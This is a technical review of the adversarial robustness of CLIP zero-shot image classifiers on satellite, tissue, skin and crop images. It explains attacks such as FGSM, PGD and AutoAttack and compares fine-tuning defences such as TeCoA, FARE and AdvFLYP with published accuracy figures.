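# Adversarial robustness of zero-shot vision-language classifiers on medical, agricultural and satellite images

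## Zero-shot classification, adversarial images and specialised imagery

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that compares pictures with text. It learned from about 400 million captioned pictures and can sort images into categories it never trained on if someone supplies the names. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Most image classifiers instead learn a fixed list of categories from labelled examples, and they need new examples and more training to add a category. Zero-shot classification is therefore appealing for images of tissue slides, satellite tiles or diseased leaves, which take experts time to label.

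CLIP, like nearly all neural networks that process images, is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Someone with access to the network can make it answer wrongly by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it still answers correctly despite such changes. Undefended CLIP has almost no robustness on any kind of picture. Researchers have developed defences, mostly on everyday photographs, and it is unclear how much of that protection extends to images that are rare on the web.

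### How CLIP turns class names into a classifier

CLIP has two encoders. One converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other converts a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In each batch, they pushed the embeddings of the true pairs closer together and those of the roughly one billion false pairings further apart. The model had to identify which caption went with which picture, but did not have to predict the caption's words.

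Classification reuses that skill. The user writes each class name into a short prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds every prompt. The image encoder embeds the picture, and the class whose prompt lies closest in direction wins. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the rule as

ŷ = arg maxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

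Here x is the image, φ the image encoder, tₖ the prompt for class k and ψ the text encoder. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still uses this rule.

As a simplified example of the arithmetic, suppose embeddings have three numbers instead of several hundred, and a satellite tile of a forest has the embedding (2, 1, 2).

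| Prompt | Text embedding | Cosine with the tile (2, 1, 2) | Cosine with an altered tile (2, 0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a satellite photo of a forest | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| a satellite photo of a river | (2, −1, 2) | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| a satellite photo of a highway | (1, −2, 2) | 0.44 | 0.58 |

For the first row, the products sum to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and both embeddings have length 3, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Forest scores highest, so the classifier picks it. The last column shows the kind of change an attacker wants, where halving one number in the tile's embedding makes the classifier pick river instead. Attackers can edit only the pixels, not the embedding itself, so they have to find pixel changes that push the embedding in a useful direction.

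CLIP also multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, capped at 100, and converts the results into probabilities. With a factor of 100, a gap of only 0.02 between the top two cosines gives odds of about seven to one. The factor never changes which class scores highest, but it changes how confident the model appears, which matters for some attacks.

Prompt wording affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs in a thousand classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by replacing bare class names with "A photo of a {label}." and a further 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates. For satellite images they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}." Two studies of the same model on the same images can therefore start from different accuracies before any attack if their prompts differ.

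### Perturbations and their budgets

An altered version z of a picture x is adversarial if the model gives it a class other than x's correct class y, z is still a valid image, and z differs from x by no more than a stated amount ε, the perturbation budget. Without a budget, an attacker could meet this definition by swapping a picture of a forest for a photograph of a river.

Researchers usually measure the difference between the original and adversarial images with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the overall change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute that change across the image.

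ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are hard to compare by eye. A colour image at CLIP's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change every value by one step, which gives an ℓ2 norm of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. The budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 that Schlarmann and colleagues use allow ℓ2 norms of up to 3.04 and 6.09. The ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 in Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look like a milder version of the same test.

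The ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 are a different test from those ℓ∞ budgets. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 127 brightness steps, which all of those ℓ∞ budgets forbid. An ℓ2 budget of 1/255 or less allows only changes that an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 also allows, and an ℓ2 budget of 1.52 or more allows all of them. Between those values, where 0.5 and 1.0 lie, each type of budget allows some changes that the other forbids, and no formula converts robust accuracy under one into robust accuracy under the other.

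The crossover also depends on image size. It falls from 1.52 to 0.65 at 96 by 96 pixels, the size to which Choi and colleagues shrink one of their collections of everyday images, so an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is strictly more generous at that size than an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a full-size image, changes each value by a third of a brightness step, which an 8-bit file cannot store. The attacker can instead change about 16,000 of the values (11%) by one full step each.

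Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With n = 150,528 and ε = 1/255, that is 590 times m. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up because they are all in the same direction. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

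### How attacks search, and why weak ones flatter

The same paper turned this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, with respect to every pixel value, and then moves each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

FGSM needs only one gradient computation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that it was designed for speed and does not try to find the best perturbation. It assumes that the loss gradient at the original image stays the same up to the edge of the perturbation budget.

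Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, steps again, and pulls the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) ),

where α is the step size and Π the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images of digits and small objects. The final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the default test.

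CLIP is much less accurate under iterated attacks than under single-step ones. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attacked six versions of CLIP on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. After FGSM, a single-step attack, the models still classified between 5.9% and 14.6% of the pictures correctly. After an iterated version of the same attack, all six scored 0%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated their robustness.

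An attack searches for a change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. The search can fail because no allowed change does this or because the attack missed one that does. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, includes both cases. The reported figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a stronger attack may lower it.

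PGD can fail to find adversarial images that exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some failures to PGD's fixed step size and others to cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. On one defended model with 81.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), an improved PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, while a wider set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. CLIP's scaling factor is relevant here because it turns small differences in cosine similarity into confident probabilities, though an attacker can use the unscaled cosines instead.

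The wider set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum standard. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not depend on how confident the model is;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and works by querying the model with random changes.

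AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models, and for all but one they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. AutoAttack has since become a common way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that uses it to rank more than 120 defended models.

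Even a good attack algorithm can fail if it runs for too few steps. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP's image encoder, output a sentence of their choosing. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, they succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000.

Another problem is that AutoAttack's second loss cannot be used on test sets with two classes, because it compares the highest class score with the third and fourth highest. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks on most of their data, but only the first on their two-class tissue images. These are the medical images in their study, so the medical figure comes from the weakest test.

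### What the attacker knows, and who might want to attack

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the model's weights to compute gradients. This access is a fairly realistic assumption for CLIP, because anyone can download the weights OpenAI published.

An adaptive attack takes into account the defence as well as the model's weights. Choi and colleagues, for example, defend CLIP by adding random noise to a picture and cleaning it with an image-generating model before classification. To test this defence fairly, they averaged the attack over 32 draws of the noise and computed gradients through the cleaning step as well as the classifier. If they had attacked the classifier alone, the result would mostly have reflected the attacker's ignorance of the defence.

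An attacker who knows neither can either compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it carries over (a transfer attack), or query the target repeatedly and learn from its answers (a query attack). Both are weaker than white-box attacks. In the ImageNet tests by Wang and colleagues, transfer attacks at 8/255 left CLIP models with 52% to 65% accuracy and query attacks left them with 30% to 49%, while iterated white-box attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

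Keeping the rest of a system secret gives little protection if its image encoder is public. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA. Both are chat models built on CLIP, but they have different language models. LLaVA's captioning score still fell from 115.5 to 25.5, presumably because both contain the same encoder.

It is less clear whether anyone has a reason to do this outside a laboratory. In the documented cases, researchers attack models to test how robust they are. For medicine, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, name misdiagnosis, insurance fraud and a loss of public confidence as possible results, and note that medical fraud is already common. The use of adversarial images for such fraud is a projection, however, and they concede that it is hard to imagine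 how an attack would work in practice against a complex diagnostic system. The most natural example is a clinic that bills for a treatment which an insurer's software must approve from a scan, because the clinic holds the file and stands to gain from altering it.

Motives in land monitoring and agriculture are hypothetical too. A landowner might want cleared forest to pass as standing forest, and a farmer might want a healthy leaf to pass as diseased to support a crop insurance claim. The farmer's case is more plausible because the farmer takes the photograph and can change any pixel before anyone else sees it. The landowner doesn't handle the satellite images, so would have to tamper with the operator's files or change how the ground looks from above.

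### The specialised test sets

Studies of CLIP on specialised imagery repeatedly use a few public datasets. The class balance of these datasets matters as much as their subject because it sets the chance level, which is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the image and always predicts the most common class.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Balance | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Satellite tiles showing types of land use in Europe | 10 | Nearly even | About 11% |
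| PCAM (PatchCamelyon) | Microscope patches of lymph-node tissue, with or without tumour | 2 | Even | 50% |
| ISIC, 2018 release | Close-up photographs of skin lesions | 7 | Two thirds are ordinary moles | About 67% |
| CropDiseases | Photographs of single leaves, healthy or diseased | 38 | Uneven | About 10% |
| Paediatric pneumonia X-rays | Chest X-rays of young children | 2 | Five in eight test images show pneumonia | About 63% |
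| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Chest X-rays of hospital patients | 14 findings, several of which may apply at once | More than half show none of them | 0.5 on a ranking score; plain accuracy misleads |

Zero-shot CLIP does poorly on several kinds of specialised image even without an attack. Radford and colleagues reported weak results on satellite images and lymph-node tumours. On the satellite dataset EuroSAT, zero-shot CLIP did worse than a simple classifier trained on CLIP's own embeddings with one labelled example per class. They also doubted whether zero-shot testing is meaningful for tasks like tumour detection, which almost no untrained person could do.

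Clean accuracy varies between studies. On EuroSAT, it is 62.6% in Schlarmann and colleagues and 42.6% in Choi and colleagues, who used a smaller version of CLIP and about 500 test images per collection. This is one reason to look at both robust accuracy and the retained share, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 15% retains a quarter of its clean accuracy.

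The retained share can be misleading, though, when clean accuracy is close to chance, as it is on PCAM. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the original CLIP and four versions that they had fine-tuned for robustness. All five had clean accuracies between 49.9% and 52.0%, on a task where random guessing would get 50%. One fine-tuned version scored 50.2% under attack at both budgets, so by this measure it retained all of its accuracy. Most likely it gives nearly every patch the same answer regardless of the image, so perturbing the image doesn't change its prediction.

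Undefended CLIP correctly classifies 27.3% of the ISIC images in Choi and colleagues' sample, but this result is harder to interpret because the baseline depends on the sample's class balance. If the seven classes are equally represented, chance is 14% and CLIP has learned something about skin. If the sample kept the dataset's natural class proportions, CLIP does far worse than a classifier that labels every image a mole. Their CropDiseases figure, 20.9%, is above chance in either case. Under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, undefended CLIP's accuracy drops to 0.0% on the leaf, satellite and skin images.

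All of these figures describe a general model classifying unfamiliar images. Such a model loses accuracy even without an attack because of domain shift, the difference between the images it learned from and those it now has to classify. A model trained on X-rays or satellite tiles usually has a higher clean accuracy, and unfamiliarity with the images doesn't explain its failures under attack. Specialised models of this kind are older than CLIP. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's training method as a simplified form of one that other researchers developed in 2020 for medical images and their accompanying text.

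## Making CLIP robust by training on everyday photographs

Most robust versions of CLIP come from adversarial fine-tuning, in which researchers take the pretrained model and train it further on images perturbed to fool it. Mądry and colleagues gave this kind of training its usual form, which nests one search inside another:

min over φ of Σᵢ max L(φ, zᵢ), where ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner search looks for the version zᵢ of each training image xᵢ that maximizes the loss L within the budget. The outer search adjusts the image encoder φ to minimize that worst-case loss.

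Every step of the inner search needs another pass through the network. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the usual computation. Starting from a pretrained model keeps the total low. Schlarmann and colleagues went through ImageNet only twice, using about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the original CLIP.

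The text encoder normally stays fixed, so class names keep their old embeddings. The methods differ mainly in the loss and the training data.

### TeCoA: matching perturbed images to class names

A conventional classifier has one numbered output per class, and adversarial training teaches it to choose the correct class even when the image has been perturbed. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, explains that the same method ruins CLIP because numbered labels have no connection to the text encoder. The image embeddings therefore drift away from the text embeddings that zero-shot classification depends on.

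Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, put the text back into the loss. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), uses

L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) ), with sₖ = cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)).

Here z is the perturbed image, y is its correct class and ψ(tₖ) is the embedding of the prompt for class k. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is near zero when the image's embedding is much closer to the correct prompt's embedding than to any other, and it grows as the probability of the correct class falls.

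CLIP multiplies the cosines by 100. With this factor, the made-up forest tile from the previous section has a loss of practically zero when unaltered (2, 1, 2). The altered tile (2, 0.5, 2), which is closer to the river prompt, has a loss of 5.8.

One training step goes like this:

1. The text encoder supplies the embedding of one prompt per class, a thousand of them for ImageNet.
2. The training program draws a batch of labelled photographs, typically 128 or 256, and usually adds a little random noise to each.
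3. It runs PGD on each picture for between two and ten steps, depending on the study, to find a perturbation that raises the loss.
4. It then holds the perturbed pictures fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the encoder's weights, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the last step, the altered tile's embedding would move towards the forest prompt (2, 2, 1) and away from the river prompt (2, −1, 2). The encoder is slightly different for each batch, so the program has to compute new perturbations every time.

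Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of more than 31 points over undefended CLIP across ImageNet and 15 test sets not used in training. They also tried visual prompts, which are learned values added to the input while the model's weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning worked better than visual prompts when the loss used text, but worse when it didn't.

TeCoA's weakness is that its loss refers only to the classes in the training set. It does not constrain how image embeddings relate to any other text, such as "lymph node tissue containing a tumour". Schlarmann and colleagues found that TeCoA training at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered the average on 13 other test sets from 73.1% to 60.0%.

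### PMG-AFT and FARE: staying close to the original model

Two methods from early 2024 try to limit this forgetting by tying the new model to the old one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep TeCoA's loss and add two terms to it. Their method, PMG-AFT, minimises

L = L(TeCoA) + α · KL( P(z) ‖ P_orig(z) ) + β · KL( P(z) ‖ P(x) ).

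P is the list of class probabilities from the model being trained, and P_orig is the list from the original CLIP. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list differs from another and is zero when they match. The α term moves the model's predictions on perturbed images closer to the original CLIP's predictions on the same images, and the β term moves them closer to the model's own predictions on the clean images. α and β are both 1 in the main experiments.

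An ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, suggests that copying the original CLIP's answers to perturbed images mostly protects clean accuracy. Some of those answers will be wrong, since the original isn't robust. TeCoA alone had 27.0% robust and 47.0% clean accuracy. Adding the pull towards the original raised these to 28.4% and 58.3%. Also adding the pull towards the clean images raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. The extra terms lengthened each pass through the training data from 551 to 849 seconds.

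FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. Its loss is

L = max ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖₂², taken over all z within the budget.

FARE minimises the squared distance between the new model's embedding of the perturbed image and the original model's embedding of the clean one. For the forest tile, the squared distance is 0.5² = 0.25, and training pushes the altered embedding back towards (2, 1, 2), regardless of where the prompts lie. FARE still trains on ImageNet's photographs, but without a list of classes to overfit to.

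Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that staying close to the original embedding preserves zero-shot classification. For two image embeddings u and v and any text embedding t,

|cos(u, t) − cos(v, t)| ≤ min(2/‖u‖, 2/‖v‖) · ‖u − v‖.

The right-hand side is 0.33 for the two forest-tile embeddings, so no prompt's cosine can differ between them by more than 0.33, even for classes not considered during training. The bound is loose (the largest change in the earlier example was 0.14), but it tightens as the distance between the embeddings shrinks.

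Accuracy depends a lot on what the fine-tuned model is trained to stay close to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried a version of PMG-AFT that compared embeddings by distance instead of comparing class probabilities. It did worse than plain TeCoA, with 22.9% robust and 38.3% clean accuracy. FARE also compares embeddings, but its target is the original model's embedding of the clean, unattacked image.

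### How the three compare

A common setup is to fine-tune on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, and average accuracy over all the test sets. The table gives robust accuracy followed by clean accuracy, as percentages, from one common comparison and two of the papers.

| Method | Common comparison | *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* | Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
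|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.7 / 61.5 | 6.6 / 52.7 (fine-tuned on clean images) | 17.4 / 60.0 |
| TeCoA | 26.5 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 43.1 | 27.0 / 47.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.8 / 42.3 | 27.5 / 37.4 | 32.0 / 55.7 |
| FARE | 20.0 / 51.0 | 17.9 / 58.7 | not tested |

TeCoA's robust accuracy is similar across the studies, but PMG-AFT's clean accuracy varies widely. Its developers reported 55.7%, which is 13 to 18 points above the other two figures. The other studies also found that PMG-AFT had higher robust accuracy than TeCoA, but by less than the original five points.

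Wang, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of PGD for these figures, and the 17.4% for undefended CLIP suggests that this attack was too weak. When they switched to AutoAttack at the same budget, accuracy fell to 1.7% for CLIP, 10.3% for TeCoA and 17.9% for PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT stayed ahead, but much of the apparent robustness under PGD was due to the weaker attack.

FARE looks like the least robust of the three defences here, but Schlarmann and colleagues found it about as robust as TeCoA. They trained with ten-step attacks at 2/255 or 4/255, whereas the model behind the 17.9% was trained with two-step attacks at 1/255. Perhaps training against such weak attacks barely changes the original model, which would also explain why FARE kept so much clean accuracy.

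### The cost in clean accuracy

All of these methods make CLIP worse on unaltered images, and how much worse depends largely on the training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE at two budgets each and averaged the results over 13 test sets.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
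| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Forgetting explains part of the loss, and FARE recovers about seven points of it. Some of the rest is probably inherent to robustness. A robust encoder must give nearly the same embedding to every version of a picture within the perturbation budget, so it cannot rely on details faint enough for an attacker to erase or fake, even if they are useful on clean pictures. Training with a larger budget rules out more of these details.

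Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. FARE trained at 2/255 loses 6.1 points on clean pictures and gains 43.1 on pictures attacked at that budget, so it classifies more pictures correctly overall once about one in eight is adversarial. For the version trained and attacked at 4/255, the threshold is more than one in four. Few systems face attacks that often, so the case for a robust model rests on some mistakes doing much more harm than others, as they would if each successful attack were a fraudulent insurance claim.

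### Richer text than a class name

Several later methods keep the basic procedure but change the text. The prompt "a photo of a dog" leaves out the grass, the collar and the colour of the coat, so an attack guided by that prompt isn't optimised to disturb the model's representation of them. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) measured this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. TeCoA's perturbations cut the average cosine similarity between the picture and its class prompt from 0.285 to 0.120, but similarity to a detailed caption fell only from 0.313 to 0.203.

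Their method, QT-AFT, has a vision-language model describe every training picture in about 50 words, close to the most that CLIP's text encoder can take. It then adds a caption term to FARE's loss:

L = ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖₂² − λ · log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(c))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(cⱼ))/τ) ).

Here c is the picture's own caption, the cⱼ are all the captions in the batch, τ is a temperature that sharpens the probabilities, and λ is 10. The caption term trains the encoder to match the perturbed picture to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch.

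Over 16 test sets, QT-AFT averaged 25.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 51.6% on clean images. FARE averaged 22.4% and 50.3%, and TeCoA 21.8% and 43.3%. Replacing the captions with class labels lowered QT-AFT's accuracy under attack to 23.3%, so about a quarter of its gain over FARE came from using any text at all and the rest from the captions. Using a captioning model a quarter of the size, which wrote shorter descriptions, lowered accuracy under attack to 24.7%.

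Waseda and colleagues also deleted words from the captions. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3%, and removing nouns lowered it to 23.2%. Captions made only of nouns gave 25.6%, almost as good as the full sentences, so the claim that descriptive words matter rests on small differences. But on a test set of textures, whose class names are mostly adjectives such as "striped", removing the nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%.

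QT-AFT's robustness gain didn't carry over to a larger CLIP, where its robust accuracy averaged 24.7%, slightly below FARE (25.5%) and TeCoA (25.0%), although its clean accuracy was the highest of the three.

SAFT, the method of *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, addresses a related problem. Perturbations can overfit to the wording of one prompt, and training on them then protects the model only narrowly. The experimenters perturbed pictures of six kinds of animal to lower their cosine similarity with "A photo of a {label}". This similarity fell for every picture, but cosine similarity with descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of them.

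SAFT therefore attacks several descriptions of each class at once, using the average

L = −(1/M) Σₘ cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y,m)),

where t_y,m is the m-th of M descriptions of the correct class. A language model writes the descriptions, and SAFT keeps the five whose embeddings lie closest to that of the class name, to exclude invented details such as a dog with wings. Without this filter, average robust accuracy fell from 35.4% to 33.6%. Using more descriptions did not reliably help.

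The 35.4% is accuracy under PGD at 1/255 after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, where clean accuracy is 55.3%. Accuracy under PGD is 3.9 points higher than that of TGA-ZSR, a 2024 method that also trains the model to attend to the right parts of a picture. Under AutoAttack the lead shrinks to 1.2 points, 30.1% against 28.9%.

Even that comparison is uncertain, because SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR's loss and other researchers have found TGA-ZSR to be much weaker. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), by Xing, Wang and colleagues, a re-run of TGA-ZSR trained on ImageNet scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A drop that large usually means that PGD failed to find existing adversarial images. SAFT's score did not collapse under AutoAttack in its developers' tests, but an independent test would be useful.

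All these texts still treat the classes as a flat list. For a picture of a Labrador, swapping the scores for "spaniel" and "truck" doesn't change TeCoA's loss. In April 2026, Dong and colleagues introduced class hierarchies into adversarial fine-tuning, so that training uses the fact that Labradors and spaniels are both dogs. Their method also has a version for chest X-rays.

### Web images in place of ImageNet

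Better text can't add objects or scenes that ImageNet's photographs lack. Two methods instead go back to the kind of data that CLIP originally learned from, and to its original loss. For a batch of N captioned pictures, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine between perturbed picture i and caption j. One logarithm scores how well each picture picks out its caption, and the other how well each caption picks out its picture. The attack perturbs the pictures to make these matches fail, and training restores them.

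*Double Visual Defense* uses adversarial training from the start. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet leads to overfitting, so they trained a new CLIP on DataComp-1B, about a billion web pictures, with a mix of original and machine-written captions. Training went through about 5.8 billion perturbed pictures in three stages, each with larger pictures and more attack steps than the last, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

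The results are far better than any that fine-tuning has produced. Averaged over the 15 classification datasets in the paper's tables, including ImageNet, clean accuracy is 71.2% and robust accuracy at 4/255 is 54.6%. FARE, trained at the same budget, averages 56.4% and 23.8%, and the original CLIP averages 73.4% and zero.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from adversarial pretraining, because the new model is also larger than the ones it beats, takes larger images, was trained on better captions, and had an additional loss for writing captions. One experiment by the same group suggests that the pretraining does matter. When they trained the chat model LLaVA on perturbed images, it collapsed if it started from an ordinary CLIP encoder but became more robust if it started from their robust encoder.

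AdvFLYP tests the same idea with much less training. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the existing CLIP on one million captioned web pictures, slightly fewer than ImageNet has. They object that TeCoA pulls hundreds of different dog pictures towards the single phrase "a photo of a dog", which CLIP's pretraining never did. But web captions are noisy, so the full version of AdvFLYP adds PMG-AFT's terms for class probabilities and similar terms for the embeddings.

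| Method, under AutoAttack at 1/255 | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.05% | 62.0% |
| FARE | 21.0% | 59.5% |
| TeCoA | 32.2% | 51.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 33.9% | 54.3% |
| AdvFLYP, contrastive loss only | 34.9% | 54.3% |
| AdvFLYP with probability terms | 37.4% | 53.9% |
| AdvFLYP with embedding terms | 35.0% | 57.5% |
| AdvFLYP with both | 37.7% | 55.8% |

These are averages over 14 test sets. The probability terms mainly improve robust accuracy, and the embedding terms mainly improve clean accuracy. But in PMG-AFT's ablation, comparing embeddings lowered both. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to the web pictures, whose embeddings the attack distorts more.

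Another experiment separated the effect of the data from that of the loss by applying the contrastive loss to ImageNet pictures with captions written for them. This beat the earlier methods but not AdvFLYP with web pictures, so both the web pictures and the contrastive loss contribute. The protection is still tied to the perturbation budget used in training. The full version's accuracy under attack falls from 37.7% at 1/255 to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

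Fine-tuning on web data doesn't by itself prevent the loss of clean accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods, all fine-tuned on the same captioned web pictures. TeCoA had the lowest clean accuracy on nearly every test set.

### What the averages hide

The test sets behind these averages mostly contain everyday photographs of pets, cars, food, flowers, aircraft and common objects. Schlarmann and colleagues' 13 sets include two specialised ones, EuroSAT (satellite tiles) and PCAM (tissue patches). Xing and colleagues' 14 sets include only one, EuroSAT. None of the averages in this section covers skin lesions, X-rays or diseased leaves.

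A poor result on one dataset barely changes such an average. AdvFLYP's 78.5% on STL-10, a set of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, contributes 5.6 points to its 37.7% average. If its robust accuracy on satellite tiles dropped to zero, the average would fall by less than one point. A method can therefore improve on average while getting worse on specialised images. For example, *Double Visual Defense* and the basic AdvFLYP both have higher overall averages than TeCoA but score lower on EuroSAT.

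PCAM distorts the averages in the opposite direction, because a model that gives every patch the same answer still scores about 50% under any attack. In the larger-model test by Waseda and colleagues, FARE scored exactly 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack, which suggests that it was giving nearly every patch the same answer. QT-AFT scored 60.7% on clean patches and 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy is 24.3% for QT-AFT, 23.5% for FARE and 22.9% for TeCoA, so QT-AFT moves from worst of the three to best.

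## White-box tests on satellite, tissue, skin and crop images

Robustness learned on everyday photographs carries over poorly to specialised images. The clearest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who attacked CLIP on diseased leaves (CropDiseases), satellite tiles (EuroSAT), skin lesions (ISIC) and eight sets of more ordinary photographs. Adversarial fine-tuning gave almost no protection on the specialised sets. Other studies report higher accuracy under attack, around 12% on satellite tiles and up to 50% on tissue patches, but a classifier that ignored the image would score about the same.

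### Eight ordinary datasets and three specialised ones

Choi and colleagues attacked ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, with 100 steps of PGD. They compared their own defence with TeCoA, which they trained against ℓ2 attacks, the same type used in the test. These are the results at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Dataset | Undefended CLIP, clean | Undefended CLIP, attacked | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | TeCoA's retained share |
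|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary sets (average) | 70.3% | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 56% |
| CropDiseases | 20.9% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 2.2% | 14% |
| EuroSAT | 42.6% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.6% | 2% |
| ISIC | 27.3% | 0.0% | 26.9% | 4.2% | 16% |

With about 500 images per dataset, 0.6% is three satellite tiles, 2.2% is 11 leaves and 4.2% is 21 skin lesions. These counts are small, but sampling error alone can't explain the gap. Even at the top of a 95% confidence interval, TeCoA would classify fewer than 7% of lesions correctly under attack.

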